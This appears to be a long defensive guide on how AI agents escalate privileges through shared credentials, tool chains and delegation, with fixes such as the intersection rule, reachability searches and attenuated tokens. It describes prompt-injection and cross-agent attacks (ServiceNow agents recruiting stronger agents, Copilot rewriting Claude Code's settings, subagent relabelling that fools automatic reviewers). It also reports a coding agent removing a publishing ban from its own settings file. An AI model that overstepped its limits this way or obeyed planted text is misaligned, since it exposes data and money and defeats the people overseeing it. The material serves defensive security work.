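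A second control may not be available yet. Microsoft's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) describes a feature that would stop makers from sharing agents that rely on unsafe identities, such as the maker's own. Microsoft planned a preview for 24 July 2026, according to itelio's copy of the notice, and a general release for September, but neither document confirms that the feature was released. An approver shouldn't count on it until someone has built a test agent with maker credentials and confirmed that the feature blocks them from sharing it.

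Microsoft now also gives agents their own identities in Entra, its identity service. Microsoft says new agents have received one automatically since 18 March 2026, and the software company Simform reports that they have been compulsory for new agents since July. A new agent's tools don't necessarily use that identity, because each tool has a separate "Credentials to use" setting. An agent can therefore have its own identity in Entra and still query the supplier database as the finance administrator.

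### Other ways to pass on the user's identity

TrueFoundry sells a gateway that sits between agents and their tools. In its set-up for Copilot Studio, a connector obtains a token on the signed-in user's behalf, and the gateway exchanges it for another token that the tool's server accepts. The builder configures both steps in settings, and the agent's code performs neither. This is a good arrangement because a confused or hijacked model cannot choose whose identity the tool receives.

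Aembit's product (2026), also for Copilot Studio, instead combines information about the user and the agent into what the company calls a "blended identity," distinct from the user's. It then issues short-lived credentials for the task and logs each access decision. Such a log could show both who made the request and which agent acted, which neither the user's credential nor the agent's can do alone. Aembit doesn't explain in its announcement how the product handles the hardest part, determining what access a task needs.

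### The formal condition for a confused deputy

Siu and colleagues describe permissions as a set *R* of pairs, in which (*x*, *y*) ∈ *R* means that *x* may access *y*. An agent becomes a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a signed-in user and

(user, resource) ∉ *R*  and  (agent, resource) ∈ *R*

In other words, the user lacks access and the agent has it. In their example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The agent has access for its administrative work and answers. For the invoice assistant, the condition holds for 39,500 supplier records per typical user, which is the administrator's 40,000 minus the user's 500.

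Siu and colleagues class this as a failure of source authorisation, their requirement that instructions come from authenticated sources. Their data isolation requirement fits the example better, because the employee is authenticated but isn't permitted to receive the salaries. Data isolation requires permission for every flow of information from its source to its destination. The difference matters to a builder because an agent that checks only whether its user has signed in will pass the source test and still give out the salaries.

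### The intersection rule

The rule that prevents this is to allow an action only if the user may do it, the agent may do it and the task needs it:

allowed actions = *P*(user) ∩ *P*(agent) ∩ *N*(task)

*P* is the set of actions each party's permissions allow, *N* is the set of actions the task needs, and ∩ means only the actions in both sets. The table applies if employees are allowed to edit the records they can see.

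| Request | With the administrator's credential | Under the intersection rule |
|---|---|---|
| An employee asks whether the company has paid a supplier among their 500 | Allowed | Allowed, for that one record |
| An employee asks for the bank details of a supplier outside their 500 | Allowed | Refused, because the employee may not see the record |
| Text in an invoice tells the assistant to change an account number while it answers a question about payment | Allowed | Refused, because the question doesn't need an edit |
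| The administrator tells the assistant to approve a payment | The database would accept it | Refused, because the assistant may only propose payments |

Under creator authority, an attacker who steals any one of the 200 employees' logins can reach 40,000 records through the assistant, though that employee should see only 500. The intersection rule limits the attacker to those 500 at most, and to one record if the task concerns a single supplier.

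The user's part of the rule is the easiest to enforce, because the database already records what each employee may see. The harness only has to present the employee's token instead of the administrator's. A company can enforce the agent's part by restricting the token and the tools. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* recommends policies that allow approved connectors and actions and block everything else.

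Working out what a task needs takes judgment. Siu and colleagues suggest formal checks or a second language model as a judge, but acknowledge that judging accurately whether a run still serves its task remains an open problem. For the invoice assistant, it would be simpler to define a few kinds of task in advance. The assistant would get only the look-up tool for a question about a payment, and the harness would add the edit tool only when the employee picks "correct a supplier record" from a menu. This is clumsier than free conversation, but it prevents text in an invoice from giving the assistant access to the edit tool.

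The rule doesn't fix permissions that are already too broad. ITWeb's *Who answers for the AI agent your team built last week?* gives the example of an agent that searches SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, with each user's own permissions. If someone has shared a site of salary data with the whole company, the agent will answer questions about salaries from any employee. Employees could already open the files, so no privileges have been escalated, but the agent makes the files much easier to find. The rule also checks one action at a time, so it can miss powers an agent gains by combining permitted actions. It protects subagents only if the same limits apply to each task they are given.

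### Where the rule is too strict

Some agents exist to give people limited access that they otherwise lack. Suppose a supplier phones reception to ask when a payment will arrive, and the receptionist is not allowed to open that supplier's record. The assistant could look up the date without revealing anything else. The intersection rule blocks this because the receptionist has no permission to read the record. The look-up also counts as a confused deputy under the formal condition, even though the company would gladly allow it.

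Microsoft recommends author authentication for low-risk cases, such as finding a support team's phone number from a postal code, and user authentication for restricted data. Author authentication is reasonable in those cases if the credential can do nothing else. In the receptionist's case, the question is harmless, but the agent answers it with the administrator's credential, which can also open the bank details.

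Creating a narrower permission is safer than abandoning the rule. The company could add an operation that takes an invoice number and returns only a payment date, and allow all 200 employees to use it. The receptionist would then have permission to see the date but not the full record. The operation would run under its own credential, which could read only invoice numbers and payment dates. Every other look-up would use the employee's credential. Hardy's compiler needed this kind of separation between its own files and the ones its users named.

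Someone should also check what an employee could learn by calling the narrow operation thousands of times. If the operation accepted a supplier's name, an employee could work through a list of suppliers and find out whom the company pays and when. Requiring an invoice number makes that harder, as long as the numbers aren't easy to guess.

The rule also needs adjusting when an agent runs without a user. For the Monday list of overdue invoices, the recipient's permissions have to take the place of the user's. If the assistant reads all 40,000 records and emails one list to everyone, employees will see invoices from suppliers they aren't allowed to look up. It could instead run once per recipient with that person's permissions, or send the full list only to people who are allowed to see every record on it.

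### How to audit an agent's permissions

One agent's tools can use different credentials, so the company should first ask the agent's maker whose account each tool uses and why. Makers sometimes don't know, so the company should then ask the owner of each system that receives the agent's requests which account they arrive under. In a company that uses Microsoft's products, the Power Platform administrator can list the agents and their environments, and the identity administrator can look up the agents' entries in Entra. If an agent's maker has left, the company should find a new owner or shut the agent down.

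The settings below are Microsoft's, but other platforms need equivalent checks.

| Setting | Where to find it | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials to use | Each tool's additional details in Copilot Studio | Maker-provided credentials on a tool that can reach restricted data |
| Control maker credential options | The environment's Features page in the Power Platform admin center | Makers can choose their own credentials in a production environment |
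| Event triggers | The agent's list of triggers | An older trigger on an agent that other people use |
| Sharing and sign-in | The agent's own settings | The whole company can use it, or nobody has to sign in |
| Creation of agent blueprints | Microsoft Entra | Any employee can create them |

Microsoft Entra creates agent identities from templates called blueprints. Topedia Blog's *Control who can create agent blueprints in Microsoft Entra* (2026) reports that ordinary users can create blueprints from November 2026 unless an administrator turns this off. A company that keeps this default may therefore have new kinds of agent identity that nobody reviewed.

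Checking every tool by hand is slow in a large company. Microsoft's list of misconfigurations includes ready-made searches for Defender, its security product. They find published agents with author authentication, tools that use the Model Context Protocol with maker credentials, unused connections that still rely on an author's login, and agents whose owners' accounts are disabled. Maester's open-source test, *AI agents should avoid using author (maker) authentication for tools*, checks for the same weakness. These checks only detect settings, so someone still has to compare what the maker and the users may see to judge whether a setting does any harm.

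The most direct test is to sign in as an ordinary employee and ask the assistant for a supplier outside that employee's 500, preferably a dummy record. If the assistant returns it, the employee has gained access through the agent. The database log will show whether the request came from the administrator, a service account or the agent's own identity. If the assistant refuses, the model may have declined a look-up that the database would have allowed. Repeating the request in different words and checking the log again can help reveal this.

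A company can find past cases by comparing two logs. Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, records when someone publishes an agent, shares it or changes its authentication, and ITWeb reports that it also records each user's interactions with a conversation reference. The supplier database records which account read or changed each supplier. An entry under the administrator's name during another employee's conversation with the assistant suggests a past case, especially if the administrator was on holiday. The lack of a matching conversation is weak evidence that the assistant wasn't involved, because Purview doesn't cover every channel and the company chooses how long to keep the records. Matching by time also becomes unreliable when several employees use the assistant at once. If the database can store the conversation reference, the harness can send it with every request so that the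 company can match entries to conversations directly.

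## Find powers that arise when tools and agents are combined

Actions that each pass the intersection rule can still combine into a larger power. A system's full authority is everything it can reach by feeding the result of one permitted step into the next, so approving tools and agents one by one doesn't reveal it.

### Two invoice agents and one payment

Suppose the company notices that its invoice assistant can both edit bank details and propose payments, so it splits the assistant into two agents. The records agent reads suppliers' emails and can update their records, including their bank details. The payments agent can pay approved suppliers what the company owes them, up to a limit, using the account number in the supplier's record. Neither agent can pay an arbitrary account on its own, because the records agent can't move money and the payments agent can't change bank details.

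This looks like separation of duties, the accounting rule that no one person should control every step of a sensitive transaction. A graph can show whether it really is. Each node is something an outsider might come to influence, and each arrow is a permitted operation that carries the influence further:

- From a supplier's email to the records agent's next action, because the agent reads the mail.
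- From that action to the account number on the record, because the agent may edit bank details.
- From the account number to a payment order, because the payments agent copies it from the record.
- From the payment order to a bank transfer, because the payments agent may pay approved suppliers.

To find what a stranger can reach, start with what the stranger already controls and keep adding whatever lies one arrow further on, until nothing new appears:

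*S*₀ = {email},  *S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ∪ {*y* : *x* → *y* for some *x* in *S*ₖ}

| Round | Records agent alone | Payments agent alone | Both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Email | Email | Email |
| 1 | Adds the records agent's action | Nothing new | Adds the records agent's action |
| 2 | Adds the account number | | Adds the account number |
| 3 | Nothing new | | Adds the payment order |
| 4 | | | Adds the bank transfer |

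Reviewing each agent separately would show only that an email can change a supplier record. When both agents are running, the sender of that email can have money paid into an account they choose. The agents never exchange a message. One writes the account number to the supplier database, and the other reads it from there. The sender doesn't have to request a payment, because the next genuine invoice will trigger one.

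Removing any of the four arrows breaks this path, but some removals are more effective than others. If the records agent stops reading email, strangers can no longer reach it that way, but a dishonest employee can still ask it to change an account number, and the calculation reaches the transfer just as quickly when it starts from an employee's request. Having a person approve each transfer instead helps only if the screen shows that the account number has changed.

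An approval works best between the record and the payment order. The payments agent would pay an account only after a member of the finance team had confirmed the account with the supplier, no matter who or what had edited the record. This restores the separation of duties, and it still works if someone later gives a third agent permission to edit supplier records. The drawback is a delay whenever a supplier changes banks.

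This approval can still fail because the records agent can also edit phone numbers. An email could therefore cause the agent to change the number that a person calls to confirm the account. The approval works only if that person calls a number the agent can't edit, such as the one in the signed contract.

### Harmless tools that together export data

A single agent can create the same problem with its own tools. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a summary for executives. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. The company permits all four calls, nobody attacks the agent and no tool malfunctions, but the email contains salary data that was for internal use only.

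*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looked for dangerous chains in 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications, and 302 of these (83%) needed more than one tool. In its main example, an agent searches the web for a software fix, downloads it, saves it as a file and runs the file. Each step makes sense for the task, but together they allow text written by a stranger to run as code.

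These numbers show what the tools allow, not how often an attack would succeed in ordinary use. The researchers reworded their test inputs until the models stopped refusing them, which raised the share that worked from 18% to 89%. The 302 chains are still a strong argument against testing one tool at a time, because no single call would have revealed them.

Wu and colleagues also traced data that one tool saves to a file, database record or cache and another later reads. Two tools can therefore combine even if they never run in the same session, as the invoice agents do through the supplier database.

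### Agents that recruit stronger agents

ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can find and call one another when one of them can't complete a task alone. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, showed how an employee with few permissions could exploit this:

1. The employee, who can't read other people's tickets, creates a ticket with instructions hidden in its description.
2. An administrator asks an agent that categorises tickets to process it. This agent follows the instructions but lacks the tools to carry them out.
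3. The platform finds a second agent on the same team, one that can read and update records.
4. The second agent copies a restricted ticket into the employee's own ticket, where the employee can read it.

In other tests, the agents gave a user the administrator role. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The agents ran with the current user's permissions, which is normally safer, but this did not help because an administrator had started the conversation. The administrator was allowed to read the restricted ticket, and the second agent was allowed to edit records. Only checking what the task needed would have exposed the problem.

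The weakness came from default settings, which put agents published to the same channel on one team and let them discover each other. In The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025), Costello called this "expected behavior" rather than a bug. ServiceNow confirmed that the behavior was intended and clarified its documentation. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, classifies the finding as risk research, not an incident. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for this problem, but its main advice doesn't require one. It recommends keeping each team small and limited to one job, and having a human supervise any tool that changes records or sends email.

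*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a similar attack in AutoGen and two other multi-agent set-ups. A user installs a web-search agent from an unverified source. It can't operate the smart lock on the front door, but it can send a message to the agent that does, and that agent unlocks the door. Text on a web page can also make a benign search agent send the same message.

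### Agents that launch or reconfigure other agents

An agent that can create or change other agents can make a stronger one instead of having to find one. Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, using two coding agents working in the same folder. Hidden text hijacks GitHub Copilot, which then edits Claude Code's settings. The next time the developer opens Claude Code, it loads those settings and runs whatever program they name. Claude Code could then widen Copilot's permissions.

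Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which did not consider it severe enough for an immediate fix. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, pointed out that well-designed agents can no longer edit their own settings, but this usual protection fails if a second agent can edit them. Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, repeated the attack in March and found it still worked even as agents' own protections improved.

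An agent can also escalate its privileges without an attacker. *Claude Code's Helpful Escalation of Privileges*, a user's account, describes an agent that removed a ban on publishing code from its own settings file, published the code and offered to restore the ban. A single account is weak evidence of how common this behaviour is, but the mechanism is plausible because the agent could edit the settings file with its normal editing tool.

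In the invoice example, the records agent could bypass the approval if it can start subagents and choose their tools. It could give a subagent a payment tool that accepts any account number, so the payment would never go through the payments agent and its list of confirmed accounts. The graph therefore needs an arrow from each agent to every agent it can launch or configure, including ones that don't exist yet. The company can remove this arrow by limiting subagents to a fixed list of tools, or by making the bank reject any account that finance hasn't confirmed.

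### Harnesses that turn a stranger's text into a user's request

Developers train models to give the most weight to standing instructions, then to the user's messages, and to give tool results no authority. The harness labels each piece of text so the model can tell which kind it is. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Gets Root* that harnesses sometimes apply the wrong label. When an agent reads a task in a stranger's file and delegates it to a subagent, the harness passes the task on as a user message, which gives the stranger's text the user's authority.

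In one test, OpenAI's Codex read a code repository in which an outsider had planted a request to start a server with an obvious backdoor. The main agent inspected the server and refused. When the planted text led it to delegate the job, a subagent running the same model started the server. The researchers repeated the test with automatic permission review, in which a second model checks each risky action. The reviewer rated the action high risk but allowed it because the transcript seemed to show that the user had approved it.

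He and colleagues then tried 13 harmful goals, such as stealing a key or deleting a database, on six coding harnesses, with up to ten attempts per goal.

| Method | Without automatic review (six harnesses) | With automatic review (three harnesses) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text stays labelled as a tool result | At most 7 of 13 goals on Gemini CLI, and at most 1 on any other | None |
| A subagent receives the text as a user message | All 13 goals on every harness | All 13 goals on every harness |

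Once the text had reached a subagent as a user message, the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time on average, but getting it there was harder. Across all attempts, the success rate without automatic review ranged from 32% on Claude Code to 100% on Codex. "All 13 goals" doesn't mean the attack works on every try, but an attacker who can plant text in many places can succeed even if many attempts fail.

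The same relabelling happened without subagents. Some harnesses store a goal or a scheduled task and later present it to the agent as a user message. The researchers tested four combinations of harness and feature, and all 13 attack goals succeeded in each. They also planted text in a custom subagent's standing instructions, which rank above the user's messages. This attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of goal and set-up when the instructions described the harmful behaviour openly, and in all 117 when they only pointed to a script that contained it.

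Claude Code's automatic review was one of the three that failed, despite its good results in Anthropic's tester study. It isn't an independent safeguard if it infers permission from the same mislabelled text as the agent. The harness should record where each delegated task came from, and the reviewer should compare the action with what a person typed. Anyone can check for this weakness by opening a subagent's log. If the first message is labelled as the user's and has no record of its origin, the reviewer cannot identify a stranger's request.

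### Splitting agents by trust

The simplest defence is to separate agents that read untrusted material from agents that can do damage. Costello's advice on teams follows this approach. It limits a hijacked agent to its own team's tools, but can't prevent harm within the team.

Isolating tools from each other can make agents much less useful. IsolateGPT is a research system that puts each tool in a separate compartment with its own model. Ji and colleagues compared it with an unprotected agent and with their own system, SEAgent, on 214 tasks from the API-Bank benchmark.

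| Tools needed | Correct calls, no defence | Correct calls, IsolateGPT | Correct calls, SEAgent | False alarms, IsolateGPT | False alarms, SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 54% | 75% | 5% | 0% |
| Two | 79% | 37% | 71% | 18% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63% | 37% | 68% | 6% | 5% |

Ji and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system, and the version they tested was an extreme form of splitting, with every tool in its own compartment. A company that divides its agents into three or four teams should lose fewer tasks, but it will still lose some that cross the boundaries between teams, and these are often the ones people wanted agents for. In the invoice example, splitting records from payments wasn't enough because both agents shared a database.

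A milder version gives an agent fewer tools for each task, as the invoice assistant's task menu would. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool a model can see as temporary authority and criticises tool selectors that handle a read-only search the same way as a transfer of funds.

### Forbidding dangerous combinations

A company can instead let agents work together but block particular sequences of actions. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that apply to every user and agent. It records each message and tool result as an arrow in a graph. People, with help from a language model, label each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads or writes, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is private or trustworthy. Agents and databases also have labels. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph for forbidden paths. For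 example, one rule would have kept the front door locked by blocking any path from an unverified agent to a sensitive tool, however many other agents lie between them.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, Slack and travel tasks with hidden instructions, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack on a second benchmark, InjecAgent. Those results depend on correct labels, and the researchers wrote the rules for the same kinds of attack that the benchmarks contain.

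There is much less evidence for systems of several agents. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for attacks between agents, so they demonstrated SEAgent only on the smart-lock attack, which it blocked. They measured how well groups of agents completed travel and mortgage tasks, but with the labels and rules turned off, so nobody knows how often the rules would block legitimate teamwork. SEAgent's usefulness also varied in the single-agent tests. A second version with its memory component turned on had 50% accuracy on two-tool tasks, compared with 74% without a defence.

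The rules would need changes before the invoice agents could use them. One rule blocks moderately or highly sensitive changes after an agent has read untrusted outside material, but the records agent's job is to act on such material, in the form of suppliers' emails. *ToolFence* (2026) warns that ignoring all authority in tool results can stop legitimate work, and proposes requesting a grant that covers the missing tool and limits its arguments. The invoice company could likewise change the rule from "deny" to "ask" for bank details. SEAgent supports this, but it also gives users an "always allow" button that creates a permanent exception. An administrator should remove that button for payments. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule covers, which is too permissive for a finance system.

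Rules about tools can also miss an attack that uses only the expected tool. *ToolFence* gives the example of a malicious message that changes the account number in a payment the user requested. Ji and colleagues used the same method against CaMeL, a defence that fixes the order of tool calls before reading any outside material. The agent made its calls in the planned order, but the attacker changed whom it let into the house.

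The other gap is that actions can be spread across separate runs. If the company bans combining a bank detail edit and a payment in the same run, the edit can still happen on Monday and the payment on Friday. SEAgent clears its graph after each round of conversation, so it would probably treat the two actions as unrelated unless the supplier record carried a warning label.

### Labelling data and checking where it goes

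ChainCaps attaches permissions to the data instead of the tools. Each piece of data has a budget *B*, the set of destinations it may still reach. When a tool *t* combines inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the output's budget is

*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

Pass(*t*) is the widest budget that the tool's output may have. Suppose the salary data may appear only on the user's screen, while the industry figures may also go out by email. The summary can then appear only on the screen, the one destination both inputs allow. Combining data never adds destinations, so no chain of calls can send the salaries anywhere the spreadsheet couldn't go. A person can approve an exception with a signed, single-use token.

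Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps with five models on 56 attacks and 26 ordinary tasks. It cut the attack success rate from 25–68%, depending on the model, to 0–4.8%. The agents completed all the ordinary tasks without ChainCaps and 96% to 100% of them with it. Its checks added 0.13 milliseconds to a typical call.

Those figures depend on careful descriptions of what each tool reads, changes and passes on. In a separate test, the system blocked 100% of attacks when experts wrote the descriptions, 91% when the writers had a checklist, and only 27% when the descriptions were naive. Naive descriptions also cut completion of ordinary tasks to 50%. A company that can't spare someone to write and maintain the descriptions probably shouldn't start with this defence.

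Even good labels can block harmless work. ChainCaps can't trace which words in a model's context produced a given sentence, so once an agent has read the salaries, everything it writes inherits their limits. In one set of difficult but legitimate tasks, 45% triggered false alarms. Clearing the context between tasks reduced this to 20%. ChainCaps also misses data that moves through a shell or a script that runs later, so an agent like PocketOS's could avoid the checks.

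For the invoice agents, a number taken from an email could have a budget that allows its use in "unconfirmed supplier details" but not in "payment." The finance team's phone call would lift the restriction. The database has to save the budget with the number, or the payments agent will treat the number as ordinary company data on Friday.

### Restricting who may launch or configure agents

This defence needs a short table showing which agents may start, call or change which others, and code outside the model to enforce it. ServiceNow already lets administrators define who may discover or invoke an agent. Coding agents' settings files should belong to an account that none of the agents can use. Rehberger recommends isolating each agent's configuration and, at least, asking the user before an agent writes to hidden settings files.

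These restrictions make agents less flexible. An agent that needs a new tool or an unusual helper has to wait for a person, and developers have to make some settings changes by hand. None of these studies measured how much work the restrictions would stop. They should matter little for the invoice agents, whose tasks are predictable, and more for research or coding agents that assemble new teams for each job.

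| Defence | Where it helps most | Main cost | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting agents by trust | A weak agent can recruit a strong one | Tasks that cross the split fail or need a person | Agents that read outside mail can call agents that change records |
| Forbidding combinations | The company knows which few sequences are dangerous | Legitimate uses of those sequences stop too | Nobody can name a forbidden sequence |
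| Labelling data by origin | Data passes through many tools | Someone must write and maintain accurate labels | The log has the account number but not its source |
| Restricting launch and configuration | Agents start helpers or share a workspace | New kinds of work wait for approval | One agent can edit another's settings |

The invoice company should start with launch restrictions and the approval for new bank accounts, which take little effort to add and are easy to check. Labels are worth adding if the agents later handle confidential data that must stay inside the company.

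### Are there too many combinations to review?

The objection to this is that the number of combinations grows too quickly for any committee to read them all. The applications in Wu and colleagues' study had about 50 tools each. Fifty tools can form 117,600 sequences of three different tools and more than 250 million sequences of five.

The calculation in the invoice example can find everything reachable without listing every path, because it needs to follow each arrow only once. Fifty tools have at most 50 × 49 = 2,450 arrows between them, and a fifty-first tool adds at most 100 more. A computer can repeat the search whenever someone adds a tool, and people only need to look at the dangerous actions it reaches.

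The number of labels can also become unmanageable if each label has to represent a different combination of permitted destinations. Jiang and colleagues show that *m* kinds of destination would need 2*ᵐ* labels, or 1,024 for ten kinds. For ten kinds, a budget needs only ten yes-or-no entries.

Wu and colleagues reduced the work further by starting from dangerous operations and tracing back to the tools that could feed them. This gave 2,388 candidate chains across all 20 applications, or about 119 each. When they checked a sample by hand, 91.5% of the chains were correct, though that figure doesn't show how many real chains the method missed. Their list of dangerous operations covers technical ones, such as running code and querying databases, so a company has to add its own, such as paying a supplier, granting a role or emailing an outsider.

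The objection is stronger for behaviour. Reid and colleagues point out that the possible states of a multi-agent system multiply with each agent, and that the same starting point can lead to different results. Testing can cover only a small part of these possibilities. A reachability search avoids the problem by checking what the permissions allow, whatever the agents do. But it will report some paths that no agent would ever take, and someone has to spend time dismissing them.

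Missing arrows are more serious than extra ones. Shells, shared folders and people who copy text between systems create connections that a list of tools won't show. It is safest to assume that an agent with a shell can reach everything its account can.

The graph also goes out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical company that reviewed its procurement agent's permissions only when it deployed the agent. Over time, other agents came to trust the agent's output. An attacker who took over one low-risk tool could then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Repeating the search before each new tool, credential or launch permission went live would have shown the path from the low-risk tool to the payments.

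## Narrow authority each time one agent delegates to another

A reachability search covers the agents a company knows about, but an agent can start a subagent during a run and give it authority too. The subagent often gets the same tools and credentials as its parent, even if its task is small. Attenuation is the rule that delegated authority may narrow at each hand-over but never widen.

### What a subagent inherits

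Claude Code subagents get almost all of their parent's tools by default, and Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* lists the exceptions. Claude Code withholds a few tools from every subagent, including the one for asking the user questions, and withholds more from subagents that run in the background. But a background subagent keeps every tool provided through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and these are often the ones that reach a company's databases and mail. If the subagent uses an MCP server already set up in the session, it shares the parent's connection and credential.

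Builders can narrow all this, but most of the settings have a catch.

| Setting | What it does | The catch |
|---|---|---|
| *tools* | Allows only the tools on a list | Anthropic's example of a restricted researcher keeps the shell, which can also change files |
| *disallowedTools* | Removes named tools | If someone misspells the setting's name, Claude Code ignores it without an error and the subagent keeps the tools |
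| *permissionMode* | Sets how the subagent asks for approval | It has no effect if the parent already skips prompts or accepts edits automatically |
| A hook in the subagent's file | Runs the builder's own check before each call | In a project folder that nobody has marked as trusted, the subagent runs without the check |
| *mcpServers* | Gives the subagent its own connection to a server | The server can be one that the parent cannot reach, which widens authority |

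Authority can also spread from a subagent to its parent. When a background subagent needs permission for a tool call, the prompt appears in the user's main session. If the user picks an answer that lasts for the rest of the session, Anthropic applies it to the main conversation as well, even if the user meant to trust only that subagent with one job.

Frameworks for building agents mostly leave this problem to the developer. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, checked MCP's authorisation specification and the defaults of three popular frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) for eight protections, including narrower authority at each hand-over, tokens that a thief cannot use elsewhere, and enforcement outside the model. The three frameworks provided none of these by default. MCP has short-lived tokens that each work for only one server, but it does not narrow authority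 when one agent delegates to another.

The evidence is limited. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the MCP specification. Two tables in their paper are also inconsistent about whether MCP covers key rotation, revocation and audit. The main finding is still believable, partly because none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, and partly because a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which they cite, found the same gap in LangGraph. Practice is probably worse than the MCP specification, since a survey they cite by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found that more than 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers offered tools with no authentication.

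### Why treat the model as untrusted?

Dantuluri and Sundi judge a system by assuming that an attacker controls everything the model writes. The system passes only if the agent still cannot exceed the authority delegated to it.

This may look too pessimistic, since newer models resist many injections, and some of the evidence for it is weak. In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave injected instructions to two small open models. One tried to carry them out in 42 of 45 cases and the other in 44, but both models are far behind the ones a company would deploy today. He and colleagues provide stronger evidence, since their relabelling attack worked on all six coding harnesses they tested.

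The PocketOS case offers a better argument, which is that an approver can test what a system refuses but can't guarantee what a model will request. A refusal also covers honest mistakes, because the database rejects the request regardless of why the agent made it. So when deciding what a model's credentials allow, it seems right to assume the worst about the model, even if it usually behaves well.

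### The rule

Let *A* be the set of actions an agent's authority covers and *N* the set of actions a subtask needs. Attenuation requires

*A*(child) ⊆ *A*(parent) ∩ *N*(subtask)  and  expiry(child) ≤ expiry(parent)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. If the first agent starts with only what the intersection rule allows, then every later agent is inside that limit too:

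*A*ₙ ⊆ *A*ₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ *A*₀

Subagents also can't exceed the limit by pooling their authority, because the union of subsets of *A*₀ is still a subset of *A*₀. This holds only if all their authority came from *A*₀. The records agent and the payments agent received theirs separately, so attenuation would not have closed the path between them.

Surapani and colleagues note that delegation can branch and merge as well as form a chain. A subagent that works for two parents and holds a token from each could use the first parent's authority on the second parent's task. Hardy's compiler failed in the same way. The harness should attach each token to a task, not to the agent.

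Delegation can carry several kinds of limit. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, distinguish six types, which the invoice assistant could use like this:

| Type of delegation | What the assistant's subagent may do |
|---|---|
| Full | Everything the assistant may do |
| Scoped | Read the printing firm's invoices |
| Conditional | Read them only from inside the company's network |
| Temporal | Read them for the next ten minutes |
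| Depth-bounded | Read them, but not pass the job to another agent |
| Group | Change a bank account only if two members of finance agree |

Full delegation amounts to impersonation, and it is close to what default inheritance gives. The other types can be combined.

Narrowing authority requires knowing which of two permissions is narrower. Access to a document is obviously narrower than access to the folder that contains it, but the comparison is less obvious between "correct a supplier's phone number" and "update contact details." Ibrahim and Li leave each organisation to decide how its permissions rank. They suggest limiting the resources an agent can reach, because listing every action it might take is impractical.

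Ibrahim and Li's system stores delegations as links in a central graph and follows them at every request. An agent may open a file only if a chain of delegation connects the agent to a user who may open that file, and only while the agent has an active session in the right part of the company. If the delegation expires or the user loses access, the agent loses access at the next request. The drawback is that every check depends on the central service. Ibrahim and Li support the design with proofs and speed tests on synthetic data, which don't show how well it works with real agents.

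### OAuth token exchange

Many companies already use OAuth, so the easiest way to put a limit into a credential may be to swap one OAuth token for another. The internet standard for this comes from Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. In the invoice example, it could work as follows:

1. The subagent's software sends the company's authorisation server the token it got from the assistant, which names the employee the work is for. It adds a second token that identifies the subagent, and says which system and permissions it wants.
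2. The server checks both tokens and applies the company's policy.
3. The server issues a new token. Its main entry names the employee, an entry called *act* (for "actor") names the subagent, and another *act* entry nested inside that one names the assistant.
4. The subagent presents the new token to the supplier database, which can log all three names.

The nested entries record the original chain, but the server doesn't have to include them. If the request leaves out the second token, the new token identifies only the employee, and the database can't detect that an agent is involved. *AIP* (2026) overstates the problem when it argues that an exchange leaves no record of the original chain.

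The standard has other gaps. It lets the subagent ask for narrower permissions but doesn't require it to, so the company has to narrow them through its own policy. It also forbids the database from using earlier agents in the chain to decide on access, so the database can't refuse a request on the ground that an untrusted agent handled the task two steps ago.

The chain may not be reliable even as a log. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up sent to a public mailing list, warns that the nested entries are not individually protected, so someone with two genuine tokens could combine entries from both into a record of events that never happened. The issuing server normally signs the token as a whole, so the attacker would presumably also need a server that signs or accepts the altered chain. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token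 Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) is a draft that proposes rules for checking the chain.

### Tokens that the holder can narrow

*CAPMAS* (2026) points out that token exchange needs a network request for every hand-over. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) designed a kind of token, called a macaroon, that avoids this request because its holder can add a restriction to it without contacting the server. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that turns a secret and a piece of text into a short code from which nobody can work out the secret.

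*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, id)
*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "read only")
*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "printing firm only")

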